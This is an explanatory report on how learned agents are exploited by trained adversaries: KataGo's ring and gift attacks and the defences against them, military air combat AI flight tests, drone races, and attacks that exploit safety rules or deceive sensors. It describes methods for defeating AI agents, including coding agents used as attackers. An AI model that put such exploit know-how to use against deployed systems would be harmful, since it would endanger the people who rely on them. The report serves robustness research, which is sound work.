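The exploiter was poor at Go in general. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. In a month on a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about novice level. It was still predicting its opponents' moves there as if it were playing KataGo, which may have made it lose some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

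Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, studied records of the exploiter's games and then used the ring attack without computer help during play. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, an independently run version of KataGo. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on Pelrine's chance of winning each game is therefore 72 per cent.

Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with that advantage would win almost every game against any opponent. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, includes a win against KataGo playing with 100,000 visits.

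Pelrine was a co-author of the study, as Gene Lee was of the ALPHA paper. But other people independently repeated the attack and beat several other leading Go programs, which is much stronger support than ALPHA's results received.

The attack transferred to some extent to other superhuman programs without human help. The exploiter had trained only against KataGo, but it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. A person who understood the idea could adapt it, and Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it was set to 100,000 visits.

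KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and analyse games. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before their search found them. A serious flaw can therefore go undiscovered through years of use by skilled people, even if people can exploit it easily once shown how.

### Defences and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with rings, at first 0.08 per cent and later a few tenths of a per cent. The original exploiter soon stopped beating versions that searched even a little. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 per cent of games against a May 2023 version with 4,096 visits.

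Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence was a simulated arms race. Over nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest exploiter, and then the exploiter trained against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. This might have removed the flaw if the convolutional design had caused it.

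They trained new exploiters against each defended program. The table gives the computing used to train each exploiter as a share of that used to train its target.

| Defended program | New attack | Exploiter's training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
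| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring around a small group | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Long ring | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The last exploiter's training looks very large relative to the transformer's, mainly because the transformer had trained only briefly and the figure includes the training of the original KataGo exploiter, from which the new one started. The additional training took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

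None of the defences stopped a newly trained exploiter, but some made the attacks harder. The 4 per cent in the table, for example, is far below the 97 per cent that the original exploiter managed against undefended KataGo at the same amount of search. The program produced by the arms race was also weaker than the undefended version, losing 66 per cent of its games against it.

Most of the successful attacks still used rings. The programs had learned to defend against particular kinds of ring but not against rings in general, although the kinds look much the same to people. KataGo's developer also wrote, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the research, that the attacks with the long ring and against the transformer were still attacks on rings.

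In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one in return. Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier board position, and the exploiter arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the exploiter's stones that had looked lost then survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marked the moves that the rule forbids. A person could avoid the trap by not offering the stones.

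Training against a known attack took fairly little computing compared with finding new ones. In the arms race, the exploiters used 18 times as much computing as the defence. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually produce a robust Go program, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

It is also hard to know when to stop looking for exploits. The original exploiter made little progress for the equivalent of a few hundred days on one graphics processor, then suddenly found a strategy that beat KataGo even when KataGo used search. A developer who had stopped just before then could have concluded that KataGo was safe.

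### Whether exploiters get an unfair advantage

One objection to these searches is that exploiters have advantages no human opponent would have. The KataGo exploiter played as many games as it needed and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. An enemy pilot facing a new combat aircraft could do neither, so a flaw that takes this much practice to find might never matter in a real fight.

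The Go results answer part of this objection. Finding the ring attack took extensive access to the target program, but Pelrine learned it from game records alone. People also used it against FineArt, a program whose code and network are not public. An enemy without access to an agent could likewise train an imitation, search the imitation for flaws, and hope the real agent shared them. This would work only if the two were similar enough, and nobody has publicly tested that for air combat.

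However, some exploits are much harder for people to use. Pelrine also tried several of the newer attacks:

- The larger ring worked on the third attempt, against the December 2023 version with 4,096 visits.
- The earlier ring attack on that version took more than 20 attempts to work once, with 512 visits.
- The gift attack worked when KataGo used a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

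Tseng and colleagues suspect that the gift attack requires a precise balance across the whole board, because KataGo must analyze the position closely enough to offer the stones but not closely enough to detect the danger. Finding out whether people can use a flaw requires testing them, because an exploiter's win rate shows only that the flaw exists.

The objection also matters less when the agent is a training opponent, because trainees may fight it for months and the air force that owns it could give an exploiter unlimited access. That access would help a developer find flaws before anyone else does.

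### Developments in 2025 and 2026

KataGo officially began supporting transformer networks in July 2026, and its developers added the first ones to the main training run in August. They describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of the ring attack against them. The earlier experiment suggests that using a transformer does not by itself remove the flaw, but the transformer in that experiment had not trained on the special ring positions, so the result may not apply to the new networks.

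Exploiters have also succeeded outside Go, winning at least 88 per cent of games against the frozen Pokémon and Street Fighter agents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent plays badly, instead of training an exploiter. In air combat, this could mean trying many combinations of starting height, speed and position to find those an agent handles worst. Such a search should take less computation than training an exploiter, but it would not by itself show how an opponent could create those situations.

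*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses senseless behavior in exploiters by requiring an exploiter's policy to be a best response to at least one possible policy of the other player. This changes little in a zero-sum game, where a perfect exploiter is already a best response to its victim. It could matter when both sides get points for surviving, as in some air combat training. An exploiter trained only to reduce the other side's score might ram it. The requirement would rule out ramming unless it also served the exploiter's own interests against some opponent.

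AI coding agents can also write and revise attacks. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) tested coding agents as attackers and defenders of a simulated driverless car and a simulated walking robot over eight rounds. The defender adapted to some attacks, but others still succeeded. In the fifth and sixth rounds of the robot experiment, the attackers increasingly targeted the new defence itself. Each machine was tested in only one run, so the results are weak evidence of how often defences would hold.

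Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied a different kind of attack by training an attacker to choose which legal actions a self-play agent could no longer take. In the largest poker game tested, the agent lost an average of 3.00 per hand under this attack, compared with 0.63 when actions disappeared at random. An ordinary opponent cannot remove legal actions this way, so the result does not measure exploitability. It is relevant to combat mainly because damage or a failed system could take away an aircraft's options, and an agent that copes with random failures may do much worse when an enemy chooses what to disable.

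### Air combat agents

No published study appears to have trained an exploiter against a frozen, learned air combat agent and reported the exploiter's win rate. The nearest example is the scripted fighter that lost in simulation because its opponent had learned to exploit its height-protection rule.

Some evidence suggests that learned agents do better against some styles of opponent than others. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports results for the separate policies that made up Lockheed's PHANG-MAN, none of which was best in every situation. The conservative shooter averaged 28 wins against aggressive agents and 22 against defensive ones, while the aggressive shooter did slightly better against defensive agents. These opponents had not trained specifically to beat PHANG-MAN, and one that had might have found a much larger weakness.

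The robot experiments give some reason to expect air combat agents to be harder to confuse. Gleave and colleagues found that exploiters did much worse in a sumo game between four-legged robots than between humanoids. They suggest this was because the exploiter controlled fewer of the numbers that its victim observed, 15 instead of 24. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which may explain some of the difference. An aircraft's position, speed and orientation likewise take relatively few numbers to describe. An aircraft that flies strangely also tends to lose speed or height, so a competent opponent can punish it, much as the sumo rules punished a fall.

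Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. Gleave and colleagues trained for 20 million steps, which would represent about 93 days of flying in Sun and Tan's simulator. One process could simulate that in a little under a day, not counting the time needed to adjust the exploiter's network. Even if air combat took 100 times as many steps, 100 processes could simulate the flying in the same time.

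Access to the agents is a more likely obstacle, since companies and air forces rarely release them. They may also have run such tests without publishing the results, so the lack of published exploits is weak evidence of robustness. A developer with an agent like Falco could train an exploiter first against its early versions, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, and then show pilots recordings of the fights it won. If the pilots could repeat the winning tactics in the simulator, the flaw would matter for training as well as for the agent's test results.

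## Flight tests and other trials outside the simulator

Learned agents have flown full-size fighters since December 2022. Their developers and the air forces involved have published far more about whether the agents flew safely than about how well they fought. A flight without accidents supports only the claim that an agent flies safely. To show that it also fights as well as it did in simulation, researchers would have to compare its results in both settings. An agent that fights well can still be easy to exploit, so they would also have to let pilots fight it many times and look for flaws.

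| Trial | What the agent flew | Opponent | What the published results cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 6 and EpiSci, 2020 | A virtual J-20 | Pilot in a real aircraft | The technology worked; no score |
| ACE, December 2022 | X-62A, an experimental F-16 | Simulated aircraft | Safe flight |
| ACE, September 2023 | X-62A | Crewed F-16 | Safe flight in close combat; the score is secret |
| Gripen E, May and June 2025 | Gripen E | Crewed Gripen D in one flight | Safe flight with real sensor data; no score |
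| HAVE REMY, 2025 | X-62A | Simulated missiles | Whether agents flew as they had in simulation |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | X-62A | Crewed T-38 trainer | Interception using a real sensor |
| VENOM, July 2026 | Modified operational F-16 | None reported | Safe flight |

None of these trials produced a published test of exploitation.

### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, and a safety pilot on board can take over from the software. In December 2022 agents from four developers flew it over several days for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that had included the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes tests against simulated opponents with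 simulated weapons. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which DARPA did not specify.

The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the X-62A began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from colliding. Some fights started with one aircraft at a disadvantage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

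The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Hefron said they had not needed to take control in the preliminary flights either, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that there were 21 of those. If the same agent had flown all 21, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on its chance of completing such a flight without a takeover would be 87 per cent. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the tests. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. The good safety record therefore reflects the work of a team that kept correcting its software, and is only weak evidence about any single agent.

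The daily changes would also have made exploits harder to find. A pilot who found a trick on one flight might have faced a different agent on the next, much as the poker professionals did when Libratus repaired its strategy overnight.

Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has released a win-loss record. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announces the dogfights without giving a result, and Hefron declined to give one to reporters because it was classified. He said the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in earlier simulations. Those simulations had no rules to stop the AI from overloading the airframe. The team added such rules before the live dogfights, so the agents that flew were more restricted than the ones that had beaten the pilots.

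Safety rules that kept the aircraft 2,000 feet apart may have restricted the agents further. An agent that had learned to rely on close head-on shots, as Falco did, would need another way to win. The published accounts do not explain what counted as a kill in the live fights, so it is unclear how much this mattered.

The agents on the X-62A also kept one of Falco's largest advantages, complete information about the opponent. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who headed the Test Pilot School during the dogfights and later moved to DARPA, told Aerospace America that they had "perfect" information and did not use live sensors. The flights therefore tested the agents in a real aircraft against a real opponent, but without the uncertainty about that opponent that a pilot faces.

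The team chose dogfighting as a hard problem on which to learn how to test AI in the air. This required safe flights and good data, but the agents did not have to win. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Kohler that people who saw the programme as a way to build a dogfighting aircraft had misunderstood its purpose.

### Simulated missiles and a real sensor

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers at Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles, in a project called HAVE REMY. They wanted to find out whether behaviour learned in simplified simulations would carry over to a real aircraft. The engineers varied the simulations at random, a technique known as domain randomisation, because an agent that copes with many slightly different simulated aircraft should also cope with the real one.

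Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and moved the best ones through increasingly detailed simulators. At least five then flew on the X-62A, in about half a dozen flights that autumn. According to Aerospace America, the crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent flew until it dodged the simulated missile, the missile hit it, or it exceeded a safety limit.

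Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents mostly did what the team expected, such as rolling over and pulling hard, or weaving. A fighter pilot would not recognise some of their other manoeuvres as standard missile evasion. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. An unfamiliar manoeuvre might confuse a human enemy, but it cannot confuse a simulated missile in that way, so the tests do not show whether it would help in a fight.

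Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and "robust sim-to-real transfer". The company gives no evasion rate and no measure of how closely the flights matched the simulations. The participants told *Aerospace America* that evasion was impossible in some scenarios and was not the main goal. This is still the most direct public evidence that a learned agent's tactical behaviour can carry over from simulation to a fighter, although it comes from the people who ran the project.

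Lockheed Martin's engineers could also recreate an agent's in-flight behavior in simulation, then correct the agent and send the update to the aircraft within hours. If a pilot found an exploit in a live fight, engineers could reproduce it and retrain the agent the same way.

In April 2026 the school ran tests called HAVE HEAT, which replaced perfect target data with data from a real sensor. The X-62A tracked a crewed T-38 jet trainer with a Legion Pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft. The agent used the pod's data to fly into position for an attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights.

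Intercepting the T-38 with an infrared sensor was harder than following exact coordinates, because the sensor measures a target's direction but does not directly measure its distance. The company does not say how many intercepts the agent attempted or whether the T-38 tried to escape. An intercept also ends about where a fight would begin. The tests support the claim that a learned agent can fly a fighter safely using real sensor data, but they do not show how well it can fight.

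### An operational F-16

The X-62A is a one-off research aircraft, but under the VENOM programme the Air Force and DARPA have modified several ordinary F-16s so that an agent can fly them without any change to the jets' core software. The pilot hands over control with a switch. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* dates the first check flights to June 2026 and the first flight with an agent in control to July. A test pilot took off, let the agent fly, and took back control to land.

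So far this is evidence only of safe flight. It matters because the next tests will use these aircraft, and their agents will have to rely on the same sensors and communications as other F-16s. Valpiani told Aerospace America that all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on AI in combat had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences. That is accurate for the 2023 dogfights but slightly overstated for HAVE HEAT, which used real target data.

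The tests will be part of Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the programme for combat beyond visual range. According to Valpiani, the agents will begin with dogfights and move on to longer-range duels, then to two-against-two and four-against-four fights. They will also face electronic warfare. He says in DARPA's announcement of the July flight that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it (DARPA, 2026).

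### A Gripen and a virtual J-20

Sweden tested a learned agent at long range a year before the VENOM flight. Centaur, which the German company Helsing trained by self-play, flew a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. A safety pilot stayed on board, and Centaur signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. Helsing (2025) says the agent used data from the aircraft's own sensors.

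On the third flight, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D. Saab (2025), which makes both aircraft, reports that the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs switched off the data Centaur received from outside the aircraft. A radar aircraft had been supplying targeting data to both sides, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

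Switching off a data source is a useful test of robustness against failures, but a much weaker one against an enemy. An enemy would choose the worst moment to cut off the data, like the attacker in Kujur's poker experiments, or might replace them with false data.

The companies released no score, and Business Standard calls the trial inconclusive about whether the agent or the pilot did better. Helsing nevertheless credits Centaur with "human-level capabilities". Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot who flew with it, said it was no longer "a given" that a pilot would win. Like Gene Lee's view of ALPHA, his opinion is informed but hard to check. Saab also owns 5 per cent of Helsing, according to Breaking Defense.

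In 2020, the American companies Red 6 and EpiSci had tried the reverse arrangement, with a real aircraft for the human and a virtual one for the agent. Dan Robinson, the head of Red 6, flew an experimental aircraft, the Berkut 540, over California. His helmet display showed a Chinese J-20 fighter controlled by EpiSci's software, which reacted to his movements. EpiSci called the software a hybrid, so it may have combined learned behaviour with written rules.

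The War Zone's *Pilot In A Real Aircraft Just Fought An AI-Driven Virtual Enemy Jet* does not report the result of the fight. The fight is weak evidence about robustness because the agent never had to fly a real aircraft and the only pilot ran one of the companies involved. The method is more promising, since a pilot could repeatedly fight the same frozen agent while feeling real g-forces, without risking a mid-air collision with it.

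### Drone races against human champions

Drone racing, unlike the fighter tests, has published scores against named champions. Small four-rotor aircraft fly through a series of gates, and each human pilot steers by video from a camera on the drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a learned system that used only its onboard camera and motion sensor. Swift raced three champions, who had each practised on the track for a week.

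Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on its chance of winning a race is about 42 per cent, so the races show that it was competitive with champions but not that it was better. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent's drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower.

The Abu Dhabi races of April 2025 were a stricter test because an independent organiser chose the track, supplied the drones and banned outside tracking systems. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which beat three human champions in three knockout rounds. None of the champions recorded a finishing time against it, and in the final the system did not record one either. The system was clearly faster, with a best time of 16.56 seconds, but three races are far too few to measure how reliable it was.

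In the next Abu Dhabi final, in January 2026, the South Korean champion Minchan Kim beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). In the early races Kim often let the faster drone lead, flew cleanly behind it and won when it crashed. In the deciding race he pushed harder from the start, and the drone clipped a gate.

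| Races | What the agent used to locate itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swift, published 2023 | Onboard sensors | Agent won 15 of 25 |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | Onboard sensors | Agent won 3 of 3 |
| *On Your Own*, 2025 | Onboard sensors | Human won |
| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | Onboard sensors | Human won 5 of 9 |
| *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing*, 2026 | External motion-capture cameras | Agent won 5 of 5 |

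The agent in the last row had the easiest conditions. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cameras around the track gave it precise positions for itself and its rival, which Kaufmann and colleagues consider an unfair advantage over a person. In *On Your Own* (2025), the agent flew without such cameras, and its best lap took 5.60 seconds, compared with 5.04 for the best human lap. The tracks, drones and pilots differed, so we cannot tell from the table how much the cameras contributed.

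Kim's patience came closest to an exploit in these races. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, whether it was ahead or behind, because it did not observe its opponent. Such an agent keeps taking risks even when it has a safe lead, and a rival who flies steadily will win whenever it crashes. By contrast, the champion Marvin Schaepper usually trailed the agent in the motion-capture races and took increasing risks to catch up. He lost all five duels and completed only 53 per cent of the distance on average.

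Drone racing gives rivals much less opportunity to deceive each other than air combat does, because both drones must pass the same gates in the same order and the leader can largely ignore the drone behind. An agent that does not observe its opponent cannot be fooled by a feint, but it also cannot avoid a collision. Under the rules of Swift's races, if both drones crashed, the one that had flown farther won. A pilot in the lead could therefore have gained by letting Swift hit their drone from behind. Kaufmann and colleagues do not report anyone doing this on purpose.

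### Noise, delay and imperfect flight models

A simulator can give an agent its opponent's exact position at every moment, whereas a real sensor provides a delayed estimate. At 1,000 feet, Falco's simulated gun covered about 17 feet on either side of its aim. A target crossing at 500 feet per second moves 50 feet in a tenth of a second, so an agent aiming at a position that old would miss. The agent can correct for the delay by assuming that the target keeps its speed and direction. If the target is turning at 9 g, the corrected position is off by 1.4 feet with a delay of a tenth of a second, but by 36 feet with a delay of half a second.

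Sensor noise can remove an exploit by making the agent's response less repeatable. In a simulator, a pilot who knows that the agent brakes when an opponent comes within a certain distance can trigger the braking precisely. With a noisy sensor, the agent may brake early, late or not at all. But the pilot can also exploit the sensor's limitations, for example by turning just after the sensor updates or staying where the sensor performs worst.

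Drone racing has exposed sensor flaws that training in simulation missed. In MonoRace, hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g. The drone's estimate of its own movement then became wrong, and it sometimes crashed. Bahnam and colleagues fixed this by switching the software to a mathematical model of the drone whenever the readings became implausible. One version completed two of four flights before the fix and all three flights after it. An opponent could try to provoke an aircraft with a similar flaw into the turn that overloads its sensor.

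Lap times in Bahnam and colleagues' simulator closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real ones less accurately, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the drone's vision. A developer could therefore correctly predict that an agent would be fast enough to win but misjudge how often it would crash.

The flight model is the other main source of error. Tiny rounding differences changed the result of some of PHANG-MAN's simulated fights, and a real aircraft differs from its model by far more. Sun and Tan measured the effect of a large mismatch by having a frozen policy, trained only with a simulated F-16, control four other simulated fighters against a fixed scripted opponent. It won 45.5 per cent of fights on average with a flight controller suited to each aircraft, but 13.2 per cent with the F-16's controller. The policy's tactical choices were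 still useful in the other aircraft, but only if a suitable controller turned them into the right movements.

An exploit that depends on a quirk of the simulator may not work in a real aircraft. A manoeuvre that rescued the agent in simulation may fail for the same reason, in which case an opponent can win by forcing the agent to attempt it.

Engineers reduce these errors in two main ways. Kaufmann and colleagues flew a drone around the real track, compared its sensor readings and movements with precise measurements, and added the typical errors to the simulator before training further. Bahnam and colleagues used domain randomisation, varying most of the drone's physical properties by 40 per cent or more in training. On its fastest lap, the real drone sometimes went outside a 30 per cent range and still flew stably.

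Training against an opponent may also affect how well drones transfer to real flight. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained some drones to beat an opponent and others to fly the course quickly on their own. The competitive drones transferred more reliably, although both groups had used the same simulator, and they coped to some degree with unfamiliar opponents. They relied on motion capture, so the result does not cover errors in onboard sensing.

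### Safety rules that an opponent can use

Real aircraft need limits on altitude, acceleration and distance from other aircraft. An agent can learn these limits through penalties in training, or a separate program can enforce them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a program of the second kind, which changes a command if it would take the aircraft past a limit. It uses a method called control barrier functions. For a minimum altitude, a simple version lets the aircraft descend only if

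rate of change of h ≥ −k × h,

where h is the height above the minimum and k is a positive number. If k is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 2,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 200 feet per second, and one 500 feet above it at up to 50. The permitted rate falls to zero at the limit. A version for a real jet also has to allow for the time the aircraft needs to pull out of a dive.

The program passed all 14 test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which a pilot tried to break the limits. Because a person was flying, the tests show that the limits can withstand a hostile pilot, but not how an agent under such limits would fare against a hostile opponent.

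A rule like this would have stopped Heron's early agents from crashing below the hard deck, as they often did. It would also make the agent more predictable. A pilot who knows the minimum altitude can chase the agent downwards and wait above for it to level off. In simulation, a learned agent has already beaten a scripted fighter with a height-protection rule this way. A minimum distance could be even easier to exploit if only one side obeyed it, because an opponent could fly straight at the agent to make it turn away.

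### Deception aimed at sensors

An agent with perfect state information always knows where its opponent is, though it can misjudge what the opponent intends. An agent that relies on sensors can be wrong about both. An enemy can jam its radar, release a decoy that resembles an aircraft, or use flares to draw an infrared sensor away from the real target. A learned policy can also react badly to accurate observations if they are unusual, as the robot runner did when it fell over at the sight of a contorted opponent.

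Deception can also protect an agent, because many exploits depend on timing and a pilot who is unsure of the agent's position cannot time them as well. An agent that uses its own decoys and jamming might therefore be harder to exploit at long distance than it was in the simulator.

Valpiani told Aerospace America that AIR's flights would explore how agents cope with the "uncertainty, deception and degradation" that pilots face, but no results have appeared.

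### The test that is still missing

No published trial has given a win-loss record for a learned agent in a real fighter against a human pilot. None has asked pilots to find a weakness in a frozen agent by fighting it repeatedly in the air, or tested in flight whether an exploit found in a simulator still works. None has reported how a learned combat agent in a real aircraft responds when an opponent actively deceives its sensors.

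Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. HAVE HEAT flew about three intercepts per flight, so 50 fights would take about 15 flights. If each flight lasted an hour, two F-16s would cost roughly $440,000 at the Air Force's internal rate, not counting engineers and preparation. By comparison, DARPA has invested more than $132 million in AIR. Secrecy and the risk of a collision are bigger obstacles, and the Air Force may already have run such tests without publishing them.
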